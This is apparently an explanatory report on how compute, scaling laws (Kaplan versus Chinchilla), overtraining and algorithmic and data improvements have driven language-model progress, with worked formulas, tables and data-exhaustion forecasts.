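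Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 study, also co-wrote another reply, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It attributes 80–90% of the performance differences among the most advanced models to training compute. It also finds that behind the frontier, better techniques, both shared and proprietary, greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This explains much of the disagreement. A group that wants to build the world's best model has needed more compute, while a group that wants to match last year's best can do so with better methods. The 80–90% figure measures what compute contributed in the past, not what adding more would contribute.

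*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) makes a more limited claim that is harder to refute. It accepts that scale can be useful but argues that the field focuses too much on it and undervalues other research. This could be true even if larger models kept improving, provided that so many people were working on scale that one more would add little.

Hooker has a commercial interest in the outcome. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes her new company, Adaption Labs, as a bet on smaller models. The companies that sell the largest models have a far larger financial stake in the opposite outcome.

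### How the forecasts and the advice turned out

Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months, as Lohn and Musser forecast. Had that trend continued, it would have reached a training run of more than 5 billion petaflop/s-days by mid-2025. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that. But compute kept growing exponentially at a slower rate and remained a main source of progress, and the shift towards algorithms was smaller than their report suggested.

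The pessimists were furthest off about future spending. Lohn and Musser judged what was affordable by comparison with large scientific projects, the most expensive of which was the Apollo programme. At the same share of GDP, Apollo would have cost about $450 billion a year when they wrote. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. This money pays for data centres that train many models and serve many users, so no single training run costs nearly that much. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a training system with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips costs $4–5 billion, and its owner can reuse it for the next model. The think tank CNAS (2024) had projected that large technology companies could pay for much more growth without government help, and so far they have.

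More spending on compute has not always led to a product worth keeping. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical results had improved as scaling laws predicted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5, used less compute in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The news site Transformer describes two explanations for this decrease that don't imply scaling is over: data centres take time to build, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

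Efficiency research therefore paid off, but mostly alongside scaling rather than in place of it. Thompson's estimate of a tenfold improvement every three years is much slower than Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for language models. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites reports that recent open models can run on modest consumer hardware and are nearly as useful as the leading coding models of late 2025. The other half of Thompson's advice, to look beyond deep learning, has been less successful, since the leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks.

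Sutton's preference for general methods has been the best guide to which approach would win. It is less useful to someone deciding how to use a small budget, for whom the advice on efficiency has held up well. Lohn and Musser's case for training researchers and giving them access to large models has also held up, because it depends on most researchers being unable to pay for the largest runs, which is even more true now. It is still unknown whether public money was better spent on talent than on chips, because nobody has measured what either would have added.

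The supply of chips may yet limit growth in the way they described. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than world chip production because, as Epoch AI points out, they still use only part of the world's AI compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips those runs need will double every year. At that rate, a share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years. Epoch AI expects another source of growth, longer training runs, to run out sooner. Longer runs have provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

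## Scaling laws and the split between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Capabilities researchers published two influential answers to the question of how to choose, in 2020 and 2022, and companies used both to decide how large to make their language models. Both answers come from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data or training compute.

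Unlike a trend over time, which plots performance against the date, a scaling law plots it against quantities the developer chooses, such as model size and the amount of training data. The developer can therefore estimate the result of each option before paying for any of them.

### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to their training runs:

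L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the results of many training runs.

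Training compute C is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and computing how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

With C fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

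L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

One hundredth of the left side is roughly how much the loss falls with 1% more parameters, and one hundredth of the right side is how much it falls with 1% more data. Either increase adds 1% to the compute. At the best split, then, parameters and data have the same marginal value. Solving for N and D gives

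N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, both N and D should grow with the square root of compute.

### Two answers, and a test

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a somewhat different formula and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as only C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should make the model 155 times larger and use 6.5 times as much data. They wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data." Their work influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By early 2022 developers had trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, though they ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

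Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed compute at nine levels, varied the model size at each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, the best use of 1,000 times as much compute is to make both the model and the dataset about 32 times larger.

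The two studies' results differ sharply for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the same compute would have been better used to train a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion. The predicted losses below use corrected constants for their formula (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348, b = 0.366), as given in Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

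| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute, as 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

For Gopher, 1% more data would have reduced the loss 2.8 times as much as 1% more parameters. By the same formula, the best split between parameters and data would have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute, even though the difference in total loss looks tiny.

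Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on tests. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse on only 4 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Because it was a quarter of the size, it also took much less compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two large runs to compare. But before training Chinchilla, they had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better, based on experiments that mostly used less than a hundredth of Gopher's compute.

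Developers could act on this result because it gave them nearly everything they needed to make a decision. They had to choose values of N and D that would achieve low loss within a fixed budget, and the formula gave the marginal value of each option. Low loss was a reasonable objective because models with lower loss generally did better on tests.

### Why the first allocation was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and several choices that barely matter for large models distorted the results for small ones.

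Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how fast model size should grow as compute increases, partly because of how they counted parameters. A language model has a table, the embedding, that converts each token into numbers the network can process. They left it out because this made their curves cleaner. By Pearce and Song's estimate, a model with 1 million other parameters has 4.7 million in its embeddings, while a model with 1 billion others has only 47 million. Between these two models, the count without embeddings grows 1,000-fold, but the full count grows only about 180-fold, so leaving out the embeddings exaggerates the growth. Assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct, Pearce and Song calculated the exponent a researcher would find by leaving out embeddings at Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes. They got 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73.

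The warm-up period also contributed. The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each step, and developers raise it from near zero to its full value during a warm-up at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models would have done best with less data than that in total, but they could not learn efficiently until the warm-up ended. Small budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of data, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose.

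Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, corrected these problems one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one dataset, copying the 2020 setup gave an exponent of 0.84. The comparable 2020 figure was 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text processed per step) lowered it to 0.73. Counting the compute in the model's last layer reduced the replicated exponent to 0.71, and a shorter warm-up for small models reduced it to 0.60. Tuning the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, which supports the split that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the earlier study's different result mainly on the way the learning rate falls later in training, but correcting that alone made little difference.

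A wrong exponent causes little error near the data it was fitted to, but the error grows with extrapolation. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as Kaplan and colleagues' largest model. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their laws would have to break down. Their recommended split increased data as C^0.27, where C is compute, but their own results on overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. They expected the contradiction to become serious at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about 3,600 and Gopher about 6,700, so both were already within that range.

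The 2022 study had a fitting error of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the third method's fitting program had stopped too early. The published error bars were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. Once corrected, the third method agreed with the other two. For Gopher's compute budget, the faulty constants give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, and the corrected ones give about 72 billion. By the corrected formula, choosing 40 billion would waste only about a tenth of the compute, because the loss changes little near the best split. The gap is wider for Grok 4's budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, where the optimal sizes are 0.9 trillion and 2.3 trillion parameters.

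*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Chinchilla's main result survives sizable changes to the data and analysis, while *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the second Chinchilla method. A formula can also predict poorly at ratios of data to parameters outside the range used to fit it. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), researchers fitted formulas only to models trained at the best ratio, then predicted the loss of models trained at other ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan and colleagues' explained only 50%.

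### Smaller models on more data

Even a perfect fit gives the best split only for a particular objective. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the loss for a given amount of training compute. A company with many users also has to pay for running the model, which takes about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) therefore fixed the model's quality and minimized the total compute for training and use, 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens the model will process for users. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with the Chinchilla split and expects T to be 10 trillion. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training this model takes 29% more compute, but running it takes 55% less, and the total falls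 by 28%. The developer therefore has to forecast demand before training starts, rather than choose the model size from the budget alone.

Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling. But when they fitted the formula only to models with ordinary ratios, it predicted a faster fall than they observed, so a developer who relied on such a fit would expect too much from extra data.

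Many developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, a practice known as overtraining. The ratio in models that anyone can download grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by August 2025 recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 study recommended. The figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the table counts only those active parameters.

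| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | over 32 trillion | 49 billion | over 650 |
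| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | over 32 trillion | 13 billion | over 2,400 |

Meta released both Llama models in the same year. Its paper on them, quoted in the online textbook chapter *Scaling laws*, describes the largest model as roughly the best size for its training budget and explains that Meta deliberately trained the smaller ones for longer. Llama 3 8B took more compute to train than Chinchilla, which is nearly nine times larger. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Developers do this to save compute both when people use the models and during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model produces many attempts at each task.

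Allowing repeated attempts strengthens the case for small models. Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a model a quarter of its size solves it 20% of the time. The small model can make four attempts with the compute the large one uses for one. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built this effect into the formula and found that the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. They confirmed this by training such models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Their projections up to 10²⁵ FLOPs are more speculative. The method also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if someone can identify the correct attempt.

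If data is scarce and compute is plentiful, the advice reverses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. With much stronger safeguards against overfitting than usual, increasing model size kept improving results, even at 140 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla split. Data is already limited enough that some developers reuse it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that never repeated text.

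### Comparing different kinds of model

The constants in a scaling law apply to one way of building and training models. Even a change within the transformer family can alter the recommended split between model size and data. A LessWrong comment, *on ai scaling*, cites estimates that the best number of tokens per parameter triples for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its experts at a time, and rises sixfold for one that uses one in 32. The ratio also depends on which parameters a researcher counts, as it did in 2020. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and its ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter if all of them count, but over 650 if only the active ones do.

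A more unusual design needs its own scaling law. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fits one for networks whose units communicate in pulses, as neurons do. The researchers then trained a model with ten times the compute of their largest earlier runs, and its loss was 2.76, compared with a predicted 2.74. Developers can use the law to choose the size of a spiking model, but not to decide whether to build one instead of a transformer.

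That kind of comparison requires building both designs and training each at several sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that by 2023 the switch to transformers was worth far more than the correction from the 2020 split to the 2022 one, which they put at 3.7-fold. A developer in 2016 with a perfect scaling law for LSTMs could have used it to find the best size for an LSTM, but not to estimate what a search for a different design might yield.

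## Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

A scaling law helps a developer get the most out of one kind of model. Researchers compare models from different years to estimate how much improvements in models and training methods have helped overall. These estimates matter mostly for capabilities research, where people use them to argue for more work on methods, data or compute. As researchers broke the overall trend into causes between 2024 and 2026, the advice it seemed to support kept changing.

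### One rate for every improvement

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI analysed 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they needed its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D, its publication date Y and its loss on a standard collection of text. They then fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with a time factor added to each error term:

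L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. The time factors shrink both errors at a steady rate, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. These "effective" parameters double every T_N = (a/g) ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every T_D = (b/h) ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles every T_C years, where

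1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Over nine years, the slow end compounds to a factor of 30 and the fast end to about 2 × 10¹⁶, which is absurd, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fast end. Their central estimate for 2014 to 2023 is a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

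The formula includes only parameters, data and the date, so "algorithms" means whatever made later models better beyond what their size and the amount of training text explain. This includes new network designs, cleaner text and any shift towards more favourable ways of running the tests. Ho and colleagues state that they can't separate better data from better use of data, or reliably measure the effect of a single innovation. They roughly estimate a 7-fold gain from the transformer, with an interval of 3 to 46.

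A researcher could reasonably conclude from this study that methods and data together had improved faster than hardware, and that a given level of performance would keep getting cheaper if the trend continued. But the formula tracks progress by date and doesn't include the number of researchers or experiments behind each year's gain. A funder therefore can't use it to estimate what more of either would add, or to decide which of the many things that changed over time deserve more work.

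### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain experimentally. They began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
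| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09-fold |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05-fold |

These gains also overlap. Multiplying all the individual improvements, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern model with the LSTM. For four changes made since the original transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They attribute the gap to parts being designed to work together. Someone who puts a Model T engine into a modern car may get a worse car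 than the Model T, and would then overestimate how much the engine alone had improved.

A laboratory choosing projects will therefore overestimate their total benefit if it combines gains that were measured separately. The most valuable change may also depend on which others the laboratory has already made.

At this small scale, the experiments explained less than a 10-fold gain. To see whether the rest of the gain appears at larger scale, the researchers used their comparison of LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. They subtracted the unavoidable loss, which they estimated at 1.9, and fitted the remaining loss to a power of training compute, C. The remaining loss fell as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cuts it by 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM.

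By these fits, that small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those improvements seem to help by about the same factor at every scale.

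Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. The 2022 correction to the recommended model sizes contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate shares from logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction, together give a gain of about 1,309-fold, so their share of the total is log 1,309 / log 3,360, or 88%.

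### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Suppose researchers invent a new method in 2018, then invent nothing else and only train larger models with it. As models grow, the old method falls further behind, as the LSTM did.

| Year | Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold | none |
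| 2020 | 10 | 200 | 20-fold | none |
| 2022 | 100 | 4,000 | 40-fold | none |

Two analysts can correctly measure different rates of progress if they use different baselines. One who compares each year's model with the old method finds that efficiency grows by a steady 41% a year, doubling every two years, while one who compares it with the new method finds no progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic example in which developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The measured efficiency gain grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at 2-fold compared with ordinary transformers.

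In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it can't represent an advantage that grows with scale, and the time factors can absorb that growth instead. Ho and colleagues had also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, but these fitted almost as well, so the historical data weren't enough to determine which formula was right.

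The advice to a laboratory depends heavily on what produced the 8-month rate. If the rate came from a steady supply of new ideas, the laboratory could stop buying chips, keep its researchers and expect efficiency to keep improving at the same pace. But if it came from using two old ideas at ever larger scale, the pace would fall sharply once compute stopped growing.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

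The final runs took three days on eight V100s, which were already old chips by then. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated curves from models with tens of millions of parameters across several orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents is off by up to 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, rather than 3,360-fold. In the summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the total was still 6,930-fold, with scale-dependent changes accounting for close to 90%. The total has since halved but that share has barely changed, so the share is safer to rely on.

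Better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and few have tried to scale LSTMs. The experiments left out data and counted only operations, so they may not measure the benefit of a change that keeps a large training run from failing but saves no operations in a small one.

The share could be too low as well as too high. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixtures of experts as a fixed 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but either result would make scale matter more.

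Ho accepted much of the criticism of his estimate. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he concluded that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading. He had become suspicious after comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At his best guess of tenfold progress a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look nearly that different.

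But Ho didn't think scale dependence explained everything. He objected that the study was "heroically extrapolating" over five powers of ten, and that the effect of scale might change with scale. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. He cited DistilBERT, a small model distilled from a larger one, as an example of what data can do. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

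### What follows if the big gains need scale

Researchers should therefore test promising ideas at several sizes before dropping them. An idea that gives a 350-fold gain at large scale may improve a small model only slightly, or even make it worse. The reverse also happens. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. So part of what a laboratory spends on compute is spending on research into methods.

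Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs instead of refining existing ones. The 88% share doesn't establish this on its own, because it also depends on how likely anyone is to find such a design. Suppose a year's work on refinements has a 50% chance of a 1.2-fold gain. Its expected value on a logarithmic scale is 0.5 × ln 1.2, or about 0.09. A year spent looking for another 352-fold change has the same expected value if its chance of success is about 1.6%, since 0.016 × ln 352 is also about 0.09. Nobody has measured whether the real chance is higher or lower, and the field has had only one or two such successes from which to estimate it.

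The same findings matter for proposals to slow AI down. Some of these combine an international limit on the size of training runs with restrictions on algorithms research, since better methods would otherwise allow more capable models within the limit. Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the restrictions. Using an earlier version of the experimental figures, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Over five years, efficiency would grow 380-fold at the first rate and 25-fold at the second. A compute limit would then work better on its own than its supporters assumed. Holding back algorithms while letting compute grow looks harder, because the best methods become too obvious to miss in larger experiments.

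Forethought also notes that the opposite inference about future progress is possible. If each new level of compute makes a different set of methods worth finding, the next set could be much richer than the last, and past progress would predict future progress poorly.

### Separating data from models

In November 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that experiments were, on the margin, the best way to get more evidence. This was rather good advice about research priorities, because it was so hard to tell explanations apart using the historical data.

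Patel and Han ran one such experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict and is therefore a poor way to compare datasets.

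At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute (51% a year), and six years of better model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase (24% a year). Changing both together gave 57% a year, which compounds to about 15-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains. So the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among parts of a model seems to exist between models and data too, even though Patel and Han found that the two contributions to the test score were mostly additive.

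Patel and Han call the obvious advice to move people from models to data naive, and they give several reasons against it.

Much of the work on models was meant to let developers use more compute, not to save compute at a fixed scale. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for one another, and researchers removed these obstacles. An experiment on small models measures almost none of this benefit. If a laboratory had moved all its researchers to work on data in 2019, it might have been unable to train a large model on the excellent text they produced.

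Data quality may also matter less for large models. Poor text takes up capacity, which is scarce in a small model, but a large model has room to learn from nearly all the data. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps at low compute but that no filtering is best with enough compute.

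Gains from better filtering also can't continue forever, because most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl.

The result also depends on which tests are used. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A company that sells a coding assistant would value the same text very differently.

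In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach notes that developers who retrain the smallest version of GPT-2 on modern text need perhaps a tenth of the tokens. But the original GPT-2 was probably trained on about ten passes through its small dataset, which is inefficient, and its balance of model size and data wasn't optimal. Gundlach guesses that better text alone reduced the tokens needed 2- to 4-fold, and that the rest of the reduction came from using text better. If so, some of the gain that seems to come from collecting better data comes from improved training methods.

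Byrnes attempted a full breakdown for one case. Andrej Karpathy's small language model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes split this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these factors as a plausible story rather than measuring them, and other combinations would fit equally well.

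### The record of a training contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and have to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset using eight H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and a description, so researchers can see what changed from one record to the next, which most studies of algorithmic progress have to guess. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

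METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by originality. Techniques that contestants took directly from a paper or software library gave a 6.7-fold speedup, techniques they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. Much of the speedup came from relatively simple changes. For example, one contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released library.

The order in which the records came suggests that contestants should shift their effort from importing ideas to inventing them, although these totals favor importing. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. METR interprets this to mean that contestants first caught up with published research and then increasingly had to come up with something new. By 2026, most of the 6.7-fold gain from importing was no longer available to a newcomer.

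Even this record contains only successes, so it isn't enough for a full estimate of marginal value. If one in fifty inventions worked and one in two imports did, importing could still be the better use of a week. METR points out the same problem with the four records that credit AI agents, since nobody reported how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used.

The contest also shows how much an annual rate depends on the period chosen. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach treats the contest's starting point as roughly equivalent to the methods of 2019, spreads a similar gain over seven years and gets 1.6-fold a year. Someone deciding whether to join the contest needs the recent rate, but the seven-year rate is probably better for forecasting progress in small models over a decade.

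It is unclear how many of these gains carry over to large models. Muon, an optimizer from the third record, did carry over, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the innovations probably won't scale. Gundlach found about the same gains on a larger version of the model, with no sign that they grow with scale as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs did. Two years of intense and well-documented competition may therefore have produced no improvements whose benefits grow with scale, the kind that his team estimates account for most past progress. This is partly because the rules keep the model small and the data fixed.

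### When public text runs out

Some trend studies identified a specific bottleneck, the supply of training data. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected the growth of training datasets and compared it with the stock of available text. They predicted that developers would use up high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050.

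In 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues replaced this with a new estimate in *Will we run out of data?* They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each factor raised their central estimate to 510 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Training on the same text several times could then increase the effective supply by a factor of 3 to 5. Epoch AI gives the resulting stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

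The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 300 trillion tokens in ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9 years, which leads to 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as their median and 2026 to 2032 as the range. Because demand grows exponentially, tripling the stock of text would delay the date by only 15 months.

The biggest change from the 2022 forecast was in what counted as good data. That forecast had treated high-quality text as a separate and much smaller stock. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, and that repeating text a few times did little harm. These findings raised the limit on usable data, and model developers were able to continue past the date forecast in 2022 for running out of high-quality text.

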